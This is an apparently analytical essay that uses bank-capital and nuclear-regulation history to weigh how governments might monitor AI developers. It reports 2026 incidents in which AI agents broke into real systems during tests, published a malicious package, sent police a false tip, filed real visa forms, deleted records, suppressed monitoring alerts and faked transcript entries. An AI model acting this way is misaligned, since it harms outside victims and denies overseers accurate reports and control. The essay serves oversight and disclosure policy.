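Under Basel I, the first international agreement on bank capital (1988), loans to companies counted in full towards the assets a bank had to hold capital against, mortgages counted for half, and the safest assets counted for nothing. Basel II, agreed in 2004, encouraged banks to derive these risk weights from their own estimates of how often borrowers would default. *The dog and the frisbee*, a speech by two Bank of England officials (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), says a large bank might need thousands of estimates for its loans, and several million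 once it includes its trading.

Suppose a bank has $4 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets: $20 billion in government bonds, $40 billion in mortgages and $40 billion in company loans.

| Situation | Risk-weighted assets | Risk-weighted ratio | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel I weights (0%, 50%, 100%) | 0 + 20 + 40 = $60 billion | 6.7% | 4% |
| Same assets, but the bank estimates weights of 15% for mortgages and 60% for company loans | 0 + 6 + 24 = $30 billion | 13.3% | 4% |
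| Basel I weights, after the bank swaps its bonds for company loans | 0 + 20 + 60 = $80 billion | 5% | 4% |

The bank doubles its risk-weighted ratio by switching to its own estimates of risk, without adding any capital. A 4 per cent fall in the value of its assets would still wipe out its capital. But when the bank swaps safe bonds for risky loans, only the risk-weighted ratio shows the added risk.

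*Predicting bank failures* (Yang, 2016) cites research which found that banks reported less risk after they adopted their own models, especially if they were short of capital. *Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2021) reports that the average risk weight on mortgages fell as low as 5 per cent at some banks, and that regulators in Sweden and Norway responded with minimum weights of 25 and 35 per cent.

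### Which ratio gave warning in 2008

Haldane and Madouros studied about 100 banks worldwide that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. They counted 37 as failed because they later went into resolution (an official winding-up or restructuring) or needed government intervention. The failed banks' leverage ratios had been 1.2 percentage points lower on average than the survivors', a difference that chance would rarely produce. The two groups' risk-weighted ratios had not differed significantly.

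The two officials also ran a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of failure change with each ratio. An extra percentage point of leverage ratio cut the odds by about 31 per cent ($e^{-0.37} \approx 0.69$). The effect of the risk-weighted ratio was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Aikman and colleagues point out that banks still reported their 2006 ratios under Basel I, which had a handful of fixed risk categories. Banks could already use their own models for trading. The comparison therefore shows that even crude risk weights made the measure worse at the largest banks. It does not test the far more detailed weights of Basel II, so it is weaker evidence about banks' own models than it may seem.

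Aikman and colleagues, in work that began at the Bank of England, extended the test to 116 large banks in 25 countries, of which 42 failed. For each measure they looked for the cut-off that best separated failures from survivors. A leverage ratio below 4.15 per cent flagged 74 per cent of the banks that failed and 35 per cent of those that survived, a gap of 39 points. The best gap for the risk-weighted ratio was about 22 points. These figures overstate how well both measures predict failure, because the researchers chose the cut-offs after seeing which banks had failed.

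Even the better measure was only good enough for choosing which banks to examine. If it flagged about 31 failures and 26 survivors, an official who closed every flagged bank would have been wrong nearly half the time. It would have flagged the Swiss bank UBS, which had a leverage ratio of 1.7 per cent and later needed state support. It would have missed Wachovia in the United States, which had a comfortable ratio of 5.6 per cent but a particularly large exposure to subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit). A supervisor had to look at the details to find that exposure.

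Haldane and Madouros also found the reverse among about 8,500 mostly small American banks, 442 of which failed. In that sample, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not. Yang split American banks by size and found that the leverage ratio did better for large banks, while both ratios mattered for small ones. One explanation is that the risk of a small bank's ordinary loans is easier to weigh correctly. Another is that American banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, which may have pushed them towards riskier assets, whose added risk the ratio does not measure.

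### Why less information can predict better

A detailed measure should do at least as well as a simple one, since it uses more information. But someone has to estimate from past cases how much each piece of information matters, and those estimates can be wrong. Statisticians divide the average error of a prediction into three parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}.$$

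Bias is the error from leaving out something relevant. Variance is the error from fitting chance features of particular cases, and noise is the error that no method can remove. A simple measure usually has more bias and less variance. Aikman and colleagues illustrate this with a forecaster who tries to recover the pattern of a whole year's temperatures in London from 30 readings. A curve with many bends fits the 30 readings best, but a much simpler curve predicts temperatures on the other days better.

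Haldane and Madouros found the same effect in bank failures. They built a model from five standard indicators (capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity), fitted it to a random sample of American banks, and used it to predict failures among about 4,300 others. They repeated this 10,000 times for each sample size. When the sample had 100 banks, the model did worse than assuming that every bank was equally likely to fail. Such a sample would contain only about five failures, hardly enough to estimate the importance of five indicators. With 1,000 banks, the model did better than that assumption but worse than a single indicator, the share of assets that the bank could quickly turn into cash.

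Banks' own risk models can have the same weakness. Aikman and colleagues simulated a bank that estimated the risk of its company loans from the previous five years of defaults. After a few calm years, the model produced a low capital requirement just before defaults returned. Losses exceeded the bank's capital about once a century, ten times as often as the rules intended. The model needed roughly 20 years of data to meet the intended rate. For the riskiest loans, however, it did better than the fixed weights, because defaults were frequent enough to provide useful data.

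Complicated measures also take longer to read. When British banks began to file regular returns in 1974, a form had about 150 entries, and a senior Bank of England official already feared that "we may miss the wood from the trees". By 2012 the banks filled in more than 7,500 cells, and planned European rules could have raised that to between 30,000 and 50,000. The quarterly form for American bank holding companies grew from 547 columns in 1986 to 2,271 in 2011. Britain also went from one supervisor for every 11,000 people in finance in 1980 to one for every 300 in 2011. Haldane and Madouros note that no regulator foresaw the crisis, so the extra data wasn't enough to warn them, though it may have had other uses.

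### Why supervisors use both

A bank that has to meet only a leverage ratio can satisfy it while holding the riskiest loans it can find, since those usually pay the most. The rule is also hard on lenders whose assets are safe, because it counts a well-secured mortgage the same as a loan to a struggling company. The BSA represents British building societies, which lend mainly on homes. It wanted the leverage ratio to serve as a cross-check on risk-weighted capital and objected to making it a parallel requirement.

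Basel III, the agreement that followed the crisis, combines the two. Yang gives the minimums as 3 per cent of total assets and 6 per cent of risk-weighted assets. Leaving out some extra buffers, a bank with total assets $A$ and risk-weighted assets $R$ needs capital of at least

$$\max(0.03A,\; 0.06R).$$

The invented bank's $4 billion of capital covers the $3.6 billion it needs under the Basel I weights. If it used its own lower weights, the risk-weighted rule would require only $1.8 billion, but the leverage rule would require $3 billion. If it swapped its bonds for company loans, the leverage rule would still require $3 billion, but the risk-weighted rule would require $4.8 billion, which is more than the bank has. Each rule therefore limits a way of getting around the other. A bank also has less reason to understate its risks, because once $R$ falls below half of $A$, further reductions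 in $R$ do not lower the capital it needs.

Haldane and Madouros wanted to go further and make the leverage ratio the main requirement for the largest banks. They also thought 3 per cent was too low, because about 4 per cent would have struck the best balance between missed failures and false alarms.

Other research also supports using a few measures. *The more the merrier* (Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues, 2021) tests different combinations of requirements on global banks from before the crisis, and concludes that the results generally favour a small portfolio of different measures. The European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body that watches for threats to the whole financial system, warns against too much simplicity as well as too much complexity (ESRB, 2019).

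### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

The bank studies suggest that a simple measure informs a government better than a detailed one when there are few past failures to estimate what matters from, the reporting company controls the inputs to the detailed measure, and officials have little time to read.

AI developers have even fewer failures to learn from than banks. No AI model is known to have caused a disaster large enough to count as catastrophic under California's law, so nobody can check whether a developer's estimate of that risk is accurate. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI still lacked a rigorous science of evaluation. Near misses could eventually provide some of the missing data, as frequent defaults did for the riskiest loans.

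Developers also control most of the inputs, since they choose the tests, run them and describe the results. Banks have at least one useful figure that they do not calculate themselves, their share price. In a sample of 45 large banks, Haldane and Madouros found that the market value of a bank's shares divided by its total assets explained about ten times as much of the pattern of failure as the risk-weighted ratio did. A developer's share price would be weak evidence of whether its agents are under control, because investors may expect to profit from a dangerous model.

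Regulators have little time to read reports in a crisis, but at other times this is only partly true for AI. A supervisor of thousands of banks can't study them all closely, while a regulator of ten frontier developers could read a long report from each every quarter.

Another advantage of the leverage ratio is that it measures capital, which absorbs losses directly. A bank with little capital is fragile whatever else is true. A simple AI measure would need a similarly close connection to danger.

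### What training compute misses

The best-known simple measure of AI is training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and an outsider could check it roughly against the size of a computing cluster. California and the EU use it to determine which models their laws cover. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, but the connection between compute and danger is loose in at least three ways.

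Better methods can produce the same abilities with less computing. Among the leading models of March 2025, Bommasani and colleagues listed QwQ-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, which has about 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for every token of text. To reach California's threshold, the model would have had to read

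$$\frac{10^{26}}{6 \times 32 \times 10^{9}} \approx 5.2 \times 10^{14} \text{ tokens},$$

or 520 trillion. The training sets that developers had described by then ran to tens of trillions at most, so QwQ-32B was almost certainly far below the threshold. (The rule leaves out later training by trial and error, but that would have had to use many times more computing than the reading did.)

Training compute also leaves out the computing used to run a model. QwQ-32B writes out long reasoning before it answers, which improves its answers without further training. Users can also run many copies. If one agent has a 1 per cent chance of breaking into a system, the chance that at least one of 300 agents working independently will succeed is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95 per cent. The number of agents also mattered in the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents shared what they had found.

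Compute also doesn't describe how a model behaves. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was dangerous partly because it was so persistent. A version that gave up at the first security barrier could have taken almost the same amount of compute to train. A regulator that looked only at compute would have treated the two models alike, just as the leverage ratio does with bonds and risky loans.

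Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools", and recommend that governments be able to change the measure a threshold uses as well as its value. Compute is probably good enough for deciding which developers must report, but it's a poor measure for deciding which of their models needs attention this week.

### What a risk report can hide

A developer's risk report can cover everything a measure of compute leaves out, including a model's behaviour, its safeguards and how the company uses it. But the report's conclusion depends on assumptions that can work like a bank's risk weights. Suppose a developer runs agents a million times a month, one run in 10,000 involves a serious unauthorised action, and the developer assumes its monitoring software catches 99 per cent of these. Its report would then give an expected total of one uncaught action a month. If the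 software actually catches 90 per cent, there will be about ten. A reader who sees only the conclusion can't tell which catch rate is right.

Events in 2026 cast doubt on several assumptions of this kind. Some of OpenAI's internal agents were able to suppress monitoring alerts, so a catch rate measured on agents that don't interfere with the monitor may be far too high. Risk estimates based on transcripts may also be unreliable, since some transcript entries in the Hugging Face case were faked. OpenAI wrongly assumed that its test environment was sealed, and other developers that assume this may be wrong too.

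To expose such assumptions in banks, British supervisors gave every bank the same hypothetical portfolio in 2009 and asked how much capital it would hold against it. Because the assets were identical, any difference in the answers came from the banks' methods. An AI regulator could likewise describe the same hypothetical model and safeguards to every developer and ask each to estimate the risk. If one company's estimate were a hundred times lower than the others', officials would know to question that company's assumptions first.

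### A few questions before the long report

Aikman and colleagues tested a short series of yes-or-no questions as a middle option between a single number and a long report. A leverage ratio below about 4.1 per cent flagged a bank at once. Banks that passed faced a question about the market value of their shares relative to risk-weighted assets, then two about how they funded themselves. The series caught 82 per cent of the banks that failed but also flagged half of those that survived. Such question trees did about as well as a regression using the same indicators when tested on banks that had not been used to fit them, and an official can follow them without statistical training.

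An AI regulator could do something similar with every model that a large developer runs, including internal ones. Officials would first ask whether an agent based on the model had entered any system without permission in the past month. If it had, they would ask for a detailed report. If not, they would ask whether the model works for hours without a human check and without its usual safeguards. If it does, they would ask whether it could reach the software that monitors it, and if it could, they would also ask for a detailed report.

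When OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July 2026, an honest answer to the opening question would have flagged the agents that had apparently taken over one of its servers. But questions are easy to write for a known case, and nobody has tested these on others. False alarms would create little extra work. If ten developers ran five models each and the questions wrongly flagged half the models, officials would have about 25 unnecessary reports to read.

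The answers would still come from the developer, which could restore a model's safeguards the day before the form was due. American bank supervisors faced this problem in the nineteenth century, when banks made their books look better before each report. From 1869 the supervisors called for the reports on surprise dates, and American banks still file "call reports". An AI regulator could also request reports without warning and ask about the day before the request arrived.

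## What rival AI developers disclosed about themselves in 2026

AI regulators have only a handful of frontier developers to compare, while bank supervisors can compare one bank with hundreds of others. But starting in July 2026, three of OpenAI's main competitors, Anthropic, Meta and Google, admitted one after another that their agents had acted on outside systems without permission. Their disclosures offer some evidence on whether competition makes developers more open or more secretive.

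Most of the break-ins happened in hacking exercises that Irregular, a testing company in Tel Aviv, had built for several developers. In these exercises, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic told its Claude models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected. One model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Another, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Google's Gemini guessed its way into one real company and used leaked logins to enter two others, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*.

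The incidents Anthropic disclosed in October were milder. One Claude model was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder, as Anderson reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). Another was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model submitted the real form on the State Department's website, according to Hoefer.

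| Developer and incident | Event | Detection | Public disclosure | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude models broke into three organisations | From April 2026 | 23–24 July | 30 July | Own review, after OpenAI's notice about Hugging Face |
| Anthropic: Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online in a British government test | Before 4 August | By 4 August | 4 August | The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the test |
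| Meta: Muse Spark 1.1 broke into an outside service | Before late July | Late July | 5 August | Notice from Irregular, then a press report |
| Anthropic: an early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | January 2026 | August | September | Own review, while preparing records for METR |
| Google: Gemini broke into three companies | May 2026 | Late July | 18 September | Notice from Irregular, then questions from the press |
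| Anthropic: a Claude model sent police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October | Own review |
| Anthropic: a Claude model filed 20 incomplete visa applications | May 2026, and August of 2025 or 2026 | Late September | 9 October | Own review |

Accounts of the visa applications differ on the year. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of them to August 2025, while HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates them to August 2026. The earlier date would mean that Anthropic took more than a year to notice them, and the later one would mean that the model filed them after Anthropic had begun to search its records for misbehaviour.

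In the one case with a full set of dates, the developer took much longer to detect the problem than to report it. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false homicide tip its AI model had submitted in Philadelphia, and another nine to tell the police. The police called the delay unacceptable, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*. But a requirement to report within 72 hours of detection would have cut the 81 days by only six.

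### How one confession led to others

OpenAI published its notice about Hugging Face on 21 July. Anthropic began to review its own hacking tests two days later and stopped all of them the same day. By 24 July it had identified three break-ins among 141,006 test runs. On 27 July it notified Irregular, which had not known about the open connection, and tried to contact the three victims. Irregular told every affected developer before the end of the month, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). OpenAI's notice therefore led to Anthropic's review, and that review is probably why Meta and Google learned, within about ten days of the notice, what their own models had done.

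When one developer discloses an event, its rivals learn what to search for and have less reason to hide an event of their own. The benefit of silence, $b$ in the earlier inequality, falls because it comes partly from not being the only company to report. The chance of discovery, $q$, rises as journalists and possible victims start asking questions.

Google informed the three businesses and federal authorities, but told the public only after The Wall Street Journal asked about the break-ins, at least seven weeks after Irregular's warning. Google argued that Gemini had stopped by itself and done no damage, and compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which researchers report weaknesses to a system's owner. The comparison is weak because a company that offers a bounty has invited people to look. Google's private notice may have been enough for the US government, depending on when it arrived,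 but other governments had to learn about the break-ins from the press.

Rivalry may also have affected how Anthropic described its incidents. In July the company listed several differences between its incidents and OpenAI's and called its own closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. It revised this in September after a fuller analysis found that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Anthropic attributed its earlier claims to relying too much on the models' own reasoning and wanting to disclose quickly. It added that one model had deleted a victim's records, which the July account had not mentioned. Officials should treat the cause given in a first notice as provisional, particularly if the company uses it to compare itself favourably with a competitor.

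Competition may have had a better effect on Anthropic's agreement with METR. Anthropic gave METR at least eight weeks and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and it let its employees share confidential information. OpenAI had allowed much less a few weeks earlier. A developer that wants customers and governments to trust it more than its rivals has a reason to offer investigators more, at least if it expects their findings to be tolerable.

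### Contractors, victims and rivals as informants

A contractor that works for several developers can see that they share a problem, even when none of them would recognise this alone. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*, Irregular had been involved in similar incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. If the law had required Irregular to tell a government about its misconfigured tests, one short notice in late July could have named Google and the other three developers without revealing how the tests worked or how well any unreleased model had done.

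Without such a duty, a contractor has good reason to keep quiet, because its income comes from the developers, who would be unlikely to hire a company that reported on them unasked. When Meta's case became public on 5 August, Irregular's spokesperson said it was the same issue that Anthropic had already disclosed and that there were "no current open issues", according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Irregular knew about Google's case by then, but the public did not hear of it for another six weeks.

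Victims were less useful, since the two that Anthropic first managed to reach had noticed nothing. Automatic defences stopped two of the events. PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software, removed Mythos 5's package after about an hour, and a filter on the police website marked the false tip as spam. But nobody realised that an AI developer was behind either event. A library or email provider that several developers' agents misuse could compare the traces they leave, if it knew what to look for.

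If victims are notified late, their evidence may also be gone. An executive at the security company Mitiga points out in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. Philadelphia police heard on day 81. The victim of the January 2026 break-in could not have heard before August, months after 90-day logs would have been deleted.

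A company can also report on another company's product, as happened before the June restrictions on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Competitors have the skill to find weaknesses in a model's safeguards and a commercial reason to look for them. They have the same reason to exaggerate, so officials need to be able to repeat the test themselves before they act. Rivals also can't test a model that its developer uses only internally.

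### What staff and investors can reveal

Employees know about unreleased models, which developers have strong reasons to hide from competitors. The internal models that developers have publicly described are mostly ones they don't plan to sell. Anthropic did not plan to release the research model involved in the July incidents, and it has no plans to release "Model 2", which it disclosed in an August risk report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Describing an upcoming product would harm a company much more, because rivals could learn what the product can do and roughly when it will be released.

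Competition gives staff other places to work, which should make it easier to leave and speak out. Researchers who change companies also bring knowledge of what went wrong at the last one. But secrecy agreements may bind former employees, and in a small industry they may worry that the next employer won't want someone who talks.

The evidence from 2026 is thin. ETV Bharat notes that Anthropic reported its fourth break-in after a researcher resigned over safety. But Anthropic says it found the incident while collecting transcripts for METR, so the resignation may have had nothing to do with the disclosure. In Meta's case, unnamed sources told the news site The Information that the model had altered the victim's internal systems, a detail missing from the Meta statement that Reuters quotes. The sources could have worked for Meta, Irregular or the victim.

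US law requires a company to tell investors the main risks to its business before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic published its filing on 26 October and devoted 93 of 335 pages to risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* reports that the company disclosed that four of its models had broken into outside systems, and that one had gained administrator access, changed settings and read a person's private information. An earlier draft acknowledged that models may recognise when they are being tested, which limits what safety tests can establish. It gave no figure for spending on safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

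An IPO filing discloses what could go wrong but gives officials little help in deciding what to examine. Companies commonly list a sprawling set of risks, the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A long list protects the company if something on it happens, and the company does not have to say how likely each risk is. Competitors also read the filing, which discourages the company from giving details about its methods and future models.

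Selling shares to the public raises the cost of both disclosing an incident and being caught hiding one. For a company worth $1 trillion, a 0.1% fall in value is $1 billion, 500 times the benefit of hiding an event in the earlier example. But a company that conceals something important from investors risks lawsuits on a similar scale, far above the $1 million maximum penalty under California's SB 53. The threat of lawsuits only discourages companies from hiding what matters to investors. A break-in at a small company may barely affect the share price and still be exactly what a government needs to know about. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has had public shareholders for years, and that did not lead to disclosure of the Gemini incidents.

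### Judging each developer by its peers

If several developers report the same kind of event, a government can compare their figures. The economist Andrei Shleifer explained how comparison can discipline companies in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985). He considered a regulator that sets prices for local monopolies, such as water companies, without knowing how cheaply they could operate. If the regulator bases each price on the company's own costs, the company gains little by cutting them, because its price will fall too. Shleifer's regulator bases each company's price on the average cost of the others:

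$$p_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} c_j.$$

Suppose three water companies have costs of $10, $11 and $12 a unit. The cheapest may charge $11.50 and makes a profit of $1.50 on each unit, while the most expensive may charge only $10.50 and loses $1.50. A company that cuts its cost by a dollar keeps the whole dollar, since its own cost does not affect its price. (The full scheme also includes a payment, set in the same way, towards the expense of becoming more efficient.)

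An AI regulator might try the same with incidents. Suppose three developers report 12, 10 and 11 incidents per million agent runs, an average of 11, and a fourth reports 1. If the fourth developer had made a million runs and its underlying rate were also 11, it would report one incident or none only about once in 5,000 times, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference. The fourth developer may be safer, or it may not have looked for incidents.

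Readers can't tell from the report whether the fourth developer has fewer incidents or finds fewer of them, because each figure is the product of two unknowns, the true rate of incidents and the share that the developer finds. All four developers could have 20 incidents per million runs and find 60, 50, 55 and 5 per cent of them, which would give the reported figures of 12, 10, 11 and 1. But if the fourth developer finds half of its incidents, its true rate is only 2 per million. Shleifer's regulator can read a company's costs in its accounts, but there is no record of an incident that nobody has found.

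The fourth developer's suspicious figure of 1 also makes honest developers look worse. The developer that reported 12 is 14 per cent above the average of the two peers with similar figures, but 64 per cent above the average of all three peers. If the regulator fined every developer that exceeded its peers' average, developers could most easily avoid the fine by searching less.

A regulator could instead test each developer's search by hiding 100 invented incidents in its records and counting how many the developer finds. If the fourth developer found 5, its estimated true rate would be $1/0.05 = 20$ per million, and if it found 50, the estimate would be 2 per million. The planted incidents would have to resemble real ones closely, or the test would measure how well the developer spots fakes.

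The regulator could then compare the share each developer found with its peers' average and reward those that beat it. A developer would gain by improving its search, much as a water company gains by cutting its costs.

### Counts that depend on the search

The figures developers disclosed in 2026 were even harder to compare. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. Anthropic's Dave Orr told the Australian committee on 6 October that his company had found no unauthorised dealings between its models and Australian government systems, "and we have looked". These disclosures don't show that Claude behaves better than OpenAI's agents. OpenAI was using about 7,000 processors, at more than $500,000 a day, to search some 50 petabytes of data for possible misbehaviour, Information Age reports. A less thorough search of the same data would have produced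 fewer notices and made OpenAI look safer.

Anthropic measured its search in transcripts, so outsiders can't tell which company searched more thoroughly. What Anthropic found also depended heavily on how it searched. Its first scan missed a batch of transcripts with internet access, including the January break-in. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This scan found the same four break-ins and nothing else as severe. Anthropic found the false tip and the visa forms as it extended its review to milder cases.

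Orr's answer may have been accurate for Australia, but it gave no information about other governments. Anthropic had found the Philadelphia tip eight days before the hearing and told the police the day after the hearing.

The choice of denominator matters as much as the effort. Three incidents in 141,006 test runs is about 21 per million, while four in 481 million transcripts is about 0.008 per million. Anthropic's rate would seem to have fallen roughly 2,500-fold even though the number of known incidents rose. The larger total includes many records that were never likely to contain a break-in. Runs also vary in length. The runs in the four break-ins each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, which offers many more opportunities for trouble than a brief exchange.

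Shleifer suggested adjusting statistically for differences between companies, but a handful of developers is too few to estimate the effect of more than one or two differences. Comparing similar agents would be simpler, for instance by counting incidents per 1,000 hours among those that have internet access and no safeguards.

Even then, the regulator would have to define what counts as an incident. The Mitiga executive counts roughly 30 cases that four developers disclosed between July and October, but estimates from his own tally of company reports and documented cases that the total is likely above 80. *Mô hình AI của Anthropic vượt giới hạn*, citing The Washington Post, reports that Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents behind its October report. A regulator can't calculate a rate without that number.

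### When every developer misses the same thing

Yardstick competition fails if companies coordinate, as Shleifer recognised. Water companies could agree to keep their costs high, but each would be tempted to cut its own costs secretly and keep the savings. With incident counts, each developer is instead tempted to keep its count low. If all four developers searched badly and reported 1 incident per million, the first to search properly would report 12 and look the most dangerous. Developers can therefore keep under-reporting without any secret agreement.

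In its filing, Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. A developer that discovers a rival's failure may therefore prefer to tell the rival privately instead of reporting it to the government. The rival could then repair the fault, but the government would not learn about it.

Developers could legitimately agree on a common way to count incidents, though their lawyers may worry about antitrust law. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit already argue that leading AI companies broke that law by agreeing to coordinate a slowdown, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO set for blastoff in key test for AI boom*. If a regulator wrote the counting rules, developers would avoid that risk and could not settle on a definition that suits them all.

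Developers can also share a weakness without knowing it. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the break-ins to a common chain of suppliers rather than to separate failures. Before July, comparing the four developers that used Irregular's tests would have shown nothing unusual, because none had reported the open connection.

Monitoring software could create a similar problem. Anthropic tried new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, and the monitors treated this as true. If every developer relied on monitors of this kind, they could all report figures that are too low because their monitors made the same mistake.

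Comparing developers can't reveal an error they all make, so a government needs at least one other kind of source. Britain had one in the summer of 2026. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for its own test. The institute reported the model's unauthorised actions on 4 August, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. It could read its own record of the test without waiting for a developer to search logs.

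## How the operators of Davis-Besse and Chernobyl informed their governments

Nuclear regulators also gather information themselves. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. It can also demand written answers from a plant's owner and order the plant to shut down. It had all these powers at Davis-Besse, a privately owned plant in Ohio, and still did not know that acid was eating through the reactor's lid. The Soviet government owned both the Chernobyl plant in Ukraine and the institutes that had designed its reactor. People in those institutes knew of a flaw that helped destroy the reactor in 1986, but the plant's operators did not.

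### What the NRC asked, and what the company answered

The water that cools a reactor like the one at Davis-Besse contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can corrode ordinary steel if it leaks. The reactor's lid, known as the vessel head, is a six-inch-thick steel cap with vertical tubes called nozzles passing through it. In the spring of 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles. Such a crack can make a nozzle break off, letting cooling water escape through the hole.

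According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the NRC then wrote in August 2001 to the owners of twelve reactors that had cracked nozzles or closely resembled Oconee's. It gave them 30 days to send plans for inspecting the nozzles by the end of the year, or to explain why their reactors were safe without an inspection. Inspecting the nozzles required a shutdown. The owners of ten reactors sent such plans. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, asked to wait until April 2002, when the reactor would already be shut down for refuelling. It maintained that the reactor met the rules and would continue to meet them, and it sent the NRC more information throughout the autumn.

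The NRC's staff had good reasons for doubt. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. The rules forbade any such leak, but the NRC thought it needed direct proof of one to order a shutdown on that ground, and it could get the proof only by shutting down the reactor. The staff instead drafted an order on the ground that the plant might be in a hazardous condition. California has a similar problem with proof under SB 53, because it needs a developer's logs to show that an incident was reportable.

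At the end of November the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to its commissioners, and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February, to run the reactor slightly cooler, and to dedicate an operator to starting the emergency cooling by hand. The NRC accepted within days. One NRC official called the measures "window dressing". Others valued the dedicated operator, but the NRC learned after agreeing to the delay that this person would have other duties.

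The NRC had also estimated the risk of waiting. It put the chance that a nozzle would break and cause a serious loss of coolant at 1 in 50 a year. FirstEnergy supplied the chance that such an accident would damage the reactor's core, 1 in 370. Together these gave

$$\frac{1}{50} \times \frac{1}{370} = \frac{1}{18{,}500} \text{ a year}.$$

That was more than five times the increase in risk at which the NRC would normally refuse to change a plant's licence. Officials said they could accept it because it would last only seven weeks. More fundamentally, GAO's consultants found that the calculation left out corrosion. Acid was dissolving the steel around one nozzle that autumn while the company and the NRC discussed whether a nozzle would snap off.

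The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had agreed to the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC denied this. GAO could not settle the matter because the agency had kept no record of the meeting where it made the decision.

In March 2002, workers cleared about 900 pounds of boric acid from the vessel head and found three cracked nozzles, much as the NRC's staff had predicted. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* reports that they also found a cavity the size of a pineapple, by chance, while repairing a nozzle. The acid had gone through the full thickness of the steel, and only a thin stainless steel lining had kept the water in. The lining was never meant to hold the pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack. The NRC's preliminary estimate was that the head would have held for another 2 to 13 months.

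FirstEnergy told the NRC about the cavity between 6 and 10 March, according to a letter from the NRC (2002), so it reported the discovery within a few days. The corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years, so a strict deadline for reporting a discovery would have made almost no difference.

### Two inspectors and a photograph

The NRC had two resident inspectors at Davis-Besse, and they had seen most of the warning signs. From late 1998 to May 2001, plant staff cleaned boric acid off the air coolers 28 times, though the coolers had seldom needed cleaning before. Acid and rust clogged the radiation monitors' filters hundreds of times. FirstEnergy made the cleaning a routine task, and NRC inspection reports described the clogged filters as a "distraction to plant personnel".

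The rule on leaks also gave the inspectors little reason to worry. It allowed a plant to lose up to one gallon of cooling water a minute from unidentified sources. Davis-Besse used to lose about 0.06 gallons a minute. After a repair in 1999 that should have fixed the main leak, it was still losing 0.15 to 0.25, well below the limit. FirstEnergy later estimated that the leak that caused the cavity was 0.025 gallons a minute, one-fortieth of the limit. A trigger based on the plant's own history, such as a doubling of the usual rate, would have led someone to look for the cause.

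A FirstEnergy official says that during a refuelling shutdown in 2000 he showed one of the inspectors a report with photographs of rust and boric acid on the vessel head. The inspector did not remember them, but told GAO he would not have thought them significant. His colleague said he would have assumed the company would clean the head before restarting the reactor, as it planned to. FirstEnergy did not finish the cleaning, though its work orders and later reports indicated that it had. An inspector could have discovered this only by looking at the head again, and the plant was producing several hundred reports a month on other problems.

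Specialists elsewhere in the NRC might have recognised what the photographs showed. The agency had known since at least 1979 that boric acid could corrode reactor parts. But its regional staff passed on only what they considered important, so the specialists never learned what the inspectors had seen. The inspector who oversaw the refuelling from the regional office had not heard of the NRC's bulletins on boric acid. From 2000, new rules also kept minor problems out of inspection reports, and the reports stopped mentioning the acid and the leaks.

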